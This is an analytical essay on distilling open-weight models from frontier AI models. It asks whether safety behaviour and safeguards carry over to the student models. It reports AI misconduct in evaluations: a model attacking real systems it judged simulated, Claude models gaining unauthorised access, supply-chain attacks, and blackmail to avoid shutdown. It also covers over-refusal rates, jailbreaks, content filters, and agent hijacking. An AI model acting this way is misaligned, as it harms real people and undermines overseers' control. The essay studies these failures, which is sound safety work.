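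The institute then replayed the scenario in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This is a particular problem for distillation, because a student model could learn to give the right answer about harm from a teacher that does not act on that answer.

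Such faults can stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one case from January, which the company found only in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This is some evidence that such cases are rare, but a small developer that copies Claude has no comparable records to search.

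METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto it, but METR says the company redacted nothing and no conclusions changed.

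If a teacher model seems safe partly because its abilities are limited, its dispositions may not be enough to keep a more capable student safe. In that case, the teacher's apparent safety is a poor reason to expect the same training to make other models safe.

Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures than most developers do, so the amount of evidence against Claude doesn't show that Claude is worse. Järviniemi and colleagues got similar results from other companies' models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results don't show whether students would inherit such behaviour, but a developer could not count on getting a teacher without it by choosing a different frontier model.

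### Why a copied norm is hard to correct

Newer Claude models attacked less often when UK AISI tested them in the scenario. Anthropic can give its customers this kind of improvement by replacing the model behind its API. An open model that had learned from Mythos 5 would stay as it was, because replacing Mythos 5 does not change the open model's weights.

To correct an inherited fault, the student's developer would have to hear about it, recognise it in the student, obtain better training data and release a new version. Users would then have to install that version, and anyone who had built another model on the old one would have to repeat the work. Correcting a fault throughout a family as widely adapted as Qwen would therefore take a lot of work. Many developers don't know which teachers contributed to the model they started from, so they might not realise that a reported fault affected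 their model.

New models can also inherit old norms. Models trained on Olmo 3's published data, for instance, can pick up R1's way of handling harmful requests. A rule that a frontier laboratory has dropped could therefore survive in open models for years. Because the weights are open, anyone with the skill can fix a copy without waiting for the original laboratory, but each copy has to be fixed separately.

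### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine three objections, mainly in the context of hiring. They reject the objections about exclusion and agency but accept that the one about information has some force.

The exclusion objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. The main reply is that, with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Even if two firms rank candidates identically, the runner-up at one can get the job at the other. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate stays jobless a third of the time under either system.

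Critics might answer that one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out under separate algorithms even when those algorithms share no bias. For example, if every firm ranks the same person second and each has a different favourite, that person gets nothing. Whether one algorithm or many would be more likely to exclude a whole group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms.

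They also consider whether monoculture removes people's chances or keeps the same people jobless year after year. They reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that any decent one responds to new qualifications and recent work. Separate algorithms can exclude the same person just as persistently. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, each hires its first choice and B gets no job. B still gets none if both firms reverse their lists the next year. A single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because hiring outcomes follow directly from its ranking.

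They find considerations on both sides about agency. If every firm used the same score, people might have little room to improve after a rejection, or everyone might be tempted to game the same test. But a sensible algorithm rewards real improvement. Separate algorithms favour people who can send many applications, and people can still game an individual firm's test.

The objection about information is stronger. Several independent evaluators know more between them than one does, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms do better when the shared one is no more accurate than each of them. They offer three qualifications:

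- Real evaluators make many of the same errors, so separate systems are less independent than the models assume.
- Firms that are free to choose will look for new information when it pays. Hedden and Raghavan cite a bound under which free choice never costs more than half of the best possible outcome. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its hiring market, but leaves other models of monoculture open.
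- One algorithm could pool everyone's estimates. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared average of all the firms' estimates did best, separate estimates came close behind, and an ordinary shared estimate did worst. Pooling may be too expensive in practice.

Hedden and Raghavan find the version of this argument about exploration most compelling. Suppose people choose one after another between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If they all see the same record, an unlucky early run can make everyone abandon the better option for good. If they belong to separate groups with separate records, some group will probably keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better option more often. In hiring, competition for candidates reduces the problem because firms cannot all hire the favourite, so some have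 to try other people. In their simulations, separate rankings still did better than an ordinary shared one, though pooling information improved overall performance even more. They add that platforms such as Google and Netflix already experiment deliberately.

### A refusal is not a job

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that much of their defence depends on two features of hiring: the number of jobs is roughly fixed, and nobody can take more than one. Lending and college admissions are similar, but one actor can win every film award, and they accept that a strict monoculture there would probably exclude more people. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Their main point about generative AI is that users want their work to differ from their competitors'.

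When a language model refuses a pharmacist's question about lethal doses, no other pharmacist gets an answer instead, whereas a job denied to one applicant usually goes to another. The model also applies its own threshold, regardless of how other models handled the same question. Hedden and Raghavan consider a hiring market that works this way, in which every firm takes anyone above a fixed score, and agree that applicants would then do better if firms used a variety of algorithms. They set the case aside because variety would have to create extra jobs. A variety of models can create extra answers, so the objection that a shared system shuts the same people out everywhere seems sound for over-refusal, even though it fails for hiring.

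Exploration also matters more for language models. Developers can all try different norms without taking anything from one another, and Hedden and Raghavan say that in this setting their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer variety. If every open model copies one laboratory's rule about medical questions, nobody finds out whether a less strict rule would do any harm.

A student can learn from several teachers, but pooling them is less promising. Averaging works in the hiring simulations because each estimate errs independently around a true value, whereas frontier models may err in the same direction, as the results for Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest. For political and cultural norms, there may be no agreed true value to average towards.

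Competition should help correct some inherited mistakes. Users notice needless refusals and can switch to another model, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix them. But few customers would see a fault like the one in Mythos 5, which appeared in a minority of long test runs, so a developer would lose little business by leaving it in place.

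## The case that abilities spread and safeguards do not

The two previous arguments depend on a student model inheriting much of its teacher's safety behaviour. Anthropic, several US officials and an industry group that Anthropic belongs to doubt that this happens. They say distilled models gain dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards on them.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and that the danger multiplies once a developer releases the weights. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, put it more mildly in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*, writing that distillers can copy abilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the strongest claim. He wrote that distillation lets foreign actors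 "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", in an April memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

A government could press a company that strips out safeguards to leave them in, but a company that never received any would have to build its own. The case in Anthropic's post and the Forum's brief depends on reasons to expect safeguards to be lost in distillation, and on other people's tests of released models. Neither document includes a safety test of a distilled model.

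### Developers ask for skills

The prompts in the disputed campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, presumably to get the newest skills. The Forum also lists scientific reasoning and image handling as usual targets. It says student models distilled for coding learn little, if any, of the teacher's safety training.

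A frontier model rarely refuses to fix a program, so its answers to such prompts contain few refusals for a student model to copy. The student's developer can delete any refusals, much as the Olmo 3 team deleted answers that mentioned other companies.

This reasoning works better for refusals than for dispositions that show in ordinary answers. Tang and Yen used only science answers to pass on a teacher's readiness to avoid harming people. A developer who discards the teacher's refusals can also use another method to train the student to refuse. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect weak refusals mainly in students whose developers do no safety work.

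### Much of the protection is outside the weights

A student model cannot copy its teacher's classifiers. This matters less if most of a frontier model's caution comes from the model itself. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best figures on this for hacking.

The researchers gave seven closed and three open models 430 pieces of software with known security flaws. They made three separate requests about each one: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and build an exploit that an attacker could use. Security experts scored how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers counted all the requests for explanations and for the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

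Five of the closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28 to 62 per cent of the safe ones. The open models, from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai, refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. These models completed 59 to 64 per cent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check automatically.

Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 5,586 came from the provider's content filter or an automatic switch to another model, rather than from the model itself. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a filter stopped it. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had produced a working exploit or proof of concept by the time the refusal was recorded. A student model trained on those transcripts up to the point of the block would learn to carry out the tasks.

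The filter immediately stopped GPT-6 Astra in 863 of its 865 refusals, so nobody can tell from this test what the model would have done. Still, these results strongly support the view that student models cannot inherit most of the protection against hacking. They also count against Kratsios's version of the claim, because a developer who distils models like these would find few refusals to strip out.

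A company that hosts an open model can add a filter to it. All ten refusals by Xiaomi's MiMo model came from its hosting provider's filter. But someone who runs the same weights on a private computer doesn't have to install one. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, by Hall, quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who thinks safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do.

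### Nobody can recall released weights

The developer of a closed model can tighten a filter after a new kind of attack, close an account or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these measures require control over access, which the developer permanently loses by releasing the weights. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals.

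This is true of every open model, whether or not it was distilled from another model. It applies equally to OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were among the safest in the Huawei study. But distillation could change how soon a dangerous ability becomes available without controls. UK AISI found that the best open models it tested matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

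Defenders can use that interval to find and repair weaknesses with the strongest closed models before attackers have anything similar. If distillation shortens the interval, it does harm even if the open model would eventually have reached the same level. Lower prices add to the problem. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, though GLM-5.2 did not get as far.

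People who welcome inherited safety compare two equally capable open models and reasonably prefer the one that learned from a safety-trained model. Anthropic compares the distilled model with the weaker one its developer would otherwise have built. A distilled model could be safer than an equally capable rival and still make serious attacks easier than the weaker model would have.

### Amodei's statement on open models

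In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and that those without dangerous capabilities "are a public good". Such models cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

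Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst case might be a model trained in secret for China's army.

In the statement, Amodei treats misuse and serious alignment problems as a secondary concern. On both, he thinks open models may carry more risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. Banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since the people who plan attacks are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

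Amodei proposes three measures instead:

- tighter controls on the sale and smuggling of advanced chips to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

In July, Amodei gave a different reason for acting against distillation from the one Anthropic had stressed in February. He argued that distillation saves computing power and so lets Chinese companies partly escape the limits on chips. Lost safeguards were not part of this argument. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from such action, though Amodei denies that the aim was ever to protect it from competition.

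Amodei was also replying to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect, and that closed models can fail in ways nobody outside would notice.

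Amodei agrees that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but he does not agree that wide access necessarily favours defenders. The main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case.

The letter has some evidence for its argument about hacking. For example, American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in, and the high rate at which closed models refused safe requests in *CyberDualEval* suggests that the Hugging Face refusal was not an isolated case. The letter has no comparable evidence for biology, and an analogy with software is not enough to dismiss Amodei's concern.

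### How released models behave

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's general abilities were close to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking abilities were close to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was phrased. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage or evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that simply asked for an exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

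The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two evaluations are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when users state bad intentions, which an attacker can leave out.

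CAISI ran the American models with their public filters on, and GLM-5.2 with no added filter. This fairly reflects what users would encounter, but it can't show whether GLM-5.2's own dispositions are weaker than Claude's. Few of the closed models' refusals in *CyberDualEval* came from the models themselves, so the difference in dispositions may be much smaller than the difference in refusals.

Chinese developers also differ from one another. A commentary in Just Security reports that a DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with cyberattacks or internet fraud. US agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of distilling the same American models. If the accusation is right, the gap between their models probably comes more from each company's own training than from the American models.

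Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The institutes used ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

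| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access and tells it to. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target. The results cover only hacking, and the institutes call them preliminary.

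Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. The delay may have given defenders a head start, but it did not produce a model that declines to write exploits. When Saebo and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 that autumn, it refused none of their 1,290 requests.

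### Did Claude's filters hold Kimi K3 back?

Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced hacking out of those answers, and K3 would have learned Claude's programming skills without its skill at exploits. The American models showed that skill only after the institutes switched off the filters.

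If this is right, a filter on the teacher model can protect people even from a student model that has no filter, because it keeps the most dangerous material out of the student's training data. That would weaken the claim that dangerous abilities spread. But The Decoder offers this only as one possible explanation, and there is little evidence for it.

An ordinary lag behind the frontier would produce much the same scores. In CAISI's earlier tests on ExploitBench, also with filters off, Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent. K3's 32 per cent is not far below those scores, and is low mainly in comparison with the newest American models. GLM-5.2 also fits the hypothesis poorly. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that it was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).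 If filters on those models had limited what it learned, it should have lagged further in hacking than in general ability, but it was about four months behind the frontier in hacking and about six in general ability. However, the suspicion is unproven, and filters may have been looser when Z.ai collected any such data.

Even if filters did hold K3 back, GLM-5.3 suggests that the effect need not last. Within a month of K3's release, Z.ai had this open model, which Axios described as nearly as good at hacking as American models. A developer can teach a student model skills it did not learn from its teacher, for instance through reinforcement learning on exploits that a program can check.

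### What inherited safety is worth once weights are public

None of these evaluations shows how much a model learned through distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions on the companies involved, concedes that the public record does not establish how central distillation is to any one laboratory's work. US agencies have since called distillation the core of six companies' development. But a model that helps with exploits might have learned this from a teacher model, its developer's own training, or both. To find out, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results.

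Inherited refusals do little to stop a skilled attacker, who can remove them or choose an equally capable model that never had them, even if most other open models refuse. They offer somewhat more protection against people who only type requests into a hosted service, since GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but describing the same work as routine security testing might be enough to get past it.

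The evaluations provide less evidence about other dangers, which ordinary users face. The most relevant result is for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads on someone's behalf. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and it resisted attacks tailored to it better than other open models did, though less well than closed American ones. This resistance protects the person using the model, who has no reason to remove it. A model that does nothing to stop hackers can also behave well in conversation. Kimi K3, for example, helped with offensive hacking but scored almost as well as Claude on a test of sycophancy.

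For the most serious kinds of misuse, an open model would be safer if it lacked the dangerous ability than if it had the ability but was trained to refuse to use it. Even if a student model faithfully copies its teacher's refusals, the dangerous knowledge is still in its weights. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as one promising approach to making open models safer.

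## The case for sharing principles and methods instead of outputs

A laboratory that wants open models to be safer can publish the norms it wants its own models to follow, how it trains them to do so, and the tests it uses to check, instead of letting other developers copy its model's answers. Each developer can then train its own model. The developer gets what the laboratory intended without the habits that the laboratory's model picked up by accident, and the laboratory doesn't give away any of its model's coding skill.

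Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, come closest to arguing outright for sharing principles and methods instead of outputs. They adapted Alibaba's open Qwen models for legal and tax work at Thomson Reuters, and they think a model's norms should be "a shared public resource", developed in the open. They also avoided large-scale distillation, because it requires a stronger teacher, which the student can rarely surpass.

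### Free texts without adopters

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its account of how Claude should think and behave, under a CC0 licence. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced the same licence for its equivalent document, along with a set of evaluation prompts. CC0 puts a work in the public domain as far as the law allows, so a developer may copy, edit or train on either text without asking permission or giving credit.

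The licences don't cover what Claude or GPT writes. If a developer has Claude turn the constitution into training examples, the usual ban on using a closed model to build a competitor may still apply.

No open developer seems to have announced training a model on either document. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the Public AI Constitution, which comes from an open project that invites public contributions, over the commercial constitutions. They objected to proprietary values that a company can change. This matters less for a CC0 text, because a developer can keep the version it has. But Anthropic wrote its constitution for Claude, so another developer would have to decide which parts suit its own model and company.

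### Demonstrations and reasons

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude's behaviour*, the company now believes that models need to understand the reasons for a rule to use good judgement in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the main experimental evidence for this.

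In a fictional scenario, the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. To try to fix this, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and tested it in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
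| Safe responses to similar traps | 30 million | 15% |
| Safe responses that also discuss the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The team got the responses that discuss ethics by instructing the model to think carefully about its obligations, then deleted that instruction before training. The model avoided the trap in every response in both sets, so the difference came from how it explained itself.

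The advice data did not resemble the test. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do before a human approves. The assistant explains the trade-offs, declines to pick a number and suggests who should decide. Training on such conversations also gave the best overall result on a broader alignment assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the test scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

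Claude first drafted the advice under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then a new instance rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. When the team skipped the rewrite, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. The drafts presumably contained some ethical reasoning too, so reasoning alone was not enough. It apparently had to match the written principles closely, which is a good argument for sharing the principles themselves.

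Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large, well-made set of these texts cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The team warns that its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and that their success at other laboratories may depend on details it has not documented.

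### What a distilled student misses

Training a student model on a teacher's ordinary answers gives it mostly examples of behaviour, with little of the reasoning behind them. A short refusal does not explain which requests are unacceptable or why, and answers to coding requests, the main target of the disputed campaigns, seldom discuss ethics. In Anthropic's experiment, the closest equivalent was training on plain safe responses, which cut misbehaviour by only a third.

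But distillation can also supply reasons. The advice data consists of Claude's answers, and the reasoning appears in the visible reply because the team had turned off the model's separate thinking. A developer could ask a frontier model for advice on hundreds of dilemmas and train on the answers. The developer could also repeat the rewriting step, since the constitution is public. Publishing principles could therefore make distillation safer as well as offer an alternative to it.

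Sharing principles and methods also looks feasible. Sonnet 4 improved by training on answers it had written and rewritten with a text as a guide, without a stronger teacher model. An open model could try the same method, but a small one may be much worse at judging its own answers against a long document.

### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues published Model Spec Midtraining in May 2026. It teaches a model the written norms before the model learns how to behave as an assistant. The method has three steps:

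1. A language model writes a large number of documents about the norms, in the style of ordinary pretraining text.
2. A base model trains on these documents in the same way as in pretraining. The stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of the desired behaviour, which may illustrate only some of the norms.

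The hope is that the model will interpret the examples in light of the norms and so behave well in situations the examples don't cover. Li and colleagues found that midtraining could influence what a model learned from later examples. They also compared rules alone with rules accompanied by the values behind them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it.

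Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the general approach in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, all open models. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter tells the clerk to favour, for instance, qualified crews that have had the fewest voyages that year, and it never mentions cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about this charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples could not show whether the clerk was following the charter or minimising cost.

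When the two motives later favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A version trained on documents about clerks who minimise cost chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The documents determined how each model generalised from the same examples, as expected from Li and colleagues' method.

The effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured cost over the charter, and the model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. These examples came from the same task as the test, so a small amount of unrelated data might do less harm. But companies routinely adapt open models for work in which profit and principle can conflict, and they may not notice that a few of their examples train the model to put profit first.

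Norms that appeared only in the midtraining documents, and not in the fine-tuning examples, carried over weakly. In another test, the fine-tuning examples illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not been trained on the charter's text. For the larger Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing a model acting on them. Midtraining had no effect on the behaviour of a Gemma model with four billion parameters, about the size a developer with little money might choose.

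OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports disappointing results. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the synthetic documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which AIs choose to behave well. After reasoning training, the model behaved no better in realistic agent tasks than one that had not been trained on the documents. On some tests, a model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did best. The documents described invented scenarios rather than a set of norms, so this was not a direct test of Li and colleagues' method, but it does show that training on a large amount of text about well-behaved AIs is not enough to make a model behave better.

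Khursheed and colleagues tested whether it matters if a model is given reasons for its rules. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, each on a different constitution with the same five rules. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second told the model that the rules applied because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a rule to favour America. When asked about their choices, the models trained on the second and third constitutions cited the reasons they had learned. But all three versions behaved similarly on tests of misalignment and honesty.

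This is weaker evidence against *Teaching Claude Why* than it first appears. The team trained only one model per constitution, and its stated reason for avoiding harm, that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, gives a model little help with unfamiliar dilemmas. Still, the result suggests that not every justification makes a rule work better. Methods other than explanation can also produce broad improvement. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour in realistic scenarios and found gains across dozens of tests, including in domains the training had not covered.

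### One text for many models

If many developers train on one constitution, its mistakes will spread to all their models. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same constitution can become much more alike. They wrote constitutions of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, from loving to malicious. GLM-4.5-Air played each character, and small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models learned to prefer its answers to their own. Each model then trained on 12,000 transcripts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

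The team ranked about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", by how readily each model adopted them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models shared a teacher as well as the constitutions, so the constitutions may not account for the whole rise.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that stated principles are easier to audit and revise than habits learned from a teacher model. People can debate a clause before anyone trains on it, and a developer that serves pharmacists can rewrite the rule about lethal doses and keep the rest. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on constitutions drawn at random from a large pool, so that the model learns to draft an answer, criticise it and revise it under whatever principles it is given. Developers could then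 share that skill and each write their own norms, without retraining the model for every change.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this kind of training teaches a model which answers count as compliant, but not what the constitution means. When principles conflict, as helpfulness and caution often do, the model settles on a balance that nobody wrote down. Baines and colleagues' results partly support this objection. After training that included the 2 per cent of conflicting examples, their model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as much as before, but it usually chose the cheaper crew.

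Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real people presumably went against Anthropic's constitution, so reading the constitution would not have revealed them. A developer who worked from that text instead of training on Mythos 5's outputs would avoid the risk of copying this fault directly, but could still produce a similar one through its own training.

### Who writes the training documents

A constitution of several pages has to be expanded into millions of tokens of training text, and in most of these experiments a frontier model wrote that text. Claude wrote Anthropic's documents. Khursheed and colleagues used one Claude model to write documents for gpt-oss-20b, another to write questions, and a third to grade the answers. A student model could also pick up Claude's habits this way, as a student in Tang and Yen's experiment picked up its teacher's habits from science answers.

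The developer does have more control here than in ordinary distillation. It chooses the subject of every document and can check each one against a written standard. It can also have its own model write the answers. Khursheed and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b answer the questions with the constitution in its instructions, kept the answers that followed the constitution, and trained the model to respond the same way without those instructions. Chen and colleagues had human experts correct or rewrite answers to follow the Public AI Constitution, and added rewrites by three open models. Using experts makes a developer less dependent on a teacher model, but few small teams can pay for them.

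### What a free method costs

Generating the text is fairly cheap. Anthropic's largest set of constitution documents came to more than 300 million tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's July price, one draft would cost about $9,000, and a full rewrite would double that. Gemma 3 27B could produce a draft for about $50, though probably of lower quality. The 3 million tokens of advice would cost less than $100 per draft even with Sol.

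Finding out what works costs far more than the final training run. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many versions of a dataset was one of the most important parts of their work. The final training run for the larger Thomson model cost less than $450,000, while the whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research, engineering and experiments that the team can reuse. Safety accounts for only part of that total, since most of the money went into a broader effort to improve the model, including its legal and tax skills. A published recipe can save a small developer some of the expense of experimenting, but only for experiments whose results carry over to its own model.

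*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer resources, which is to build constitution-consistent behaviour into small add-ons to a model's weights. A developer can train the add-ons on a base model and then attach them to the finished assistant. They improved resistance to jailbreaks even though their training data contained no harmful requests. Developers can increase the add-ons' strength, but the assistant then refuses more harmless requests.

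Developers still have to test the result, whatever method they use. When Chen and colleagues retrained Qwen to follow their constitution, its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3 per cent, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. A small team that measured only the values it set out to change would have missed that drop. After further training, the finished Thomson model scored 93.4 on the safety tests.

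## Whether refusals transfer

A student model can train on thousands of a safer model's refusals and become more willing to help with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found this when they trained three open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Most safety training is in English, so harmful requests are known to succeed more often in other languages, especially less common ones. The researchers were trying to fix this weakness.

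The team sent o1-mini 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and trained each student on the replies. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices, here about 0.5 per cent of all parameters. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, and GPT-4o marked each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (garbled or irrelevant). On this test, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers 3.1 per cent of the time.

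| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all of o1-mini's replies | After training on its plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The middle result held up for Gemma and Qwen when the team repeated the training. Llama's small rise was not statistically significant, and three of its four runs ended slightly below the starting rate, though with more invalid answers. Part of Qwen's decline came from better fluency. Before training, Qwen gave invalid answers to 87 per cent of the prompts in Swahili, which was not in the training data. After training, fewer of its Swahili answers were invalid and more were unsafe.

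### Careful answers as bad examples

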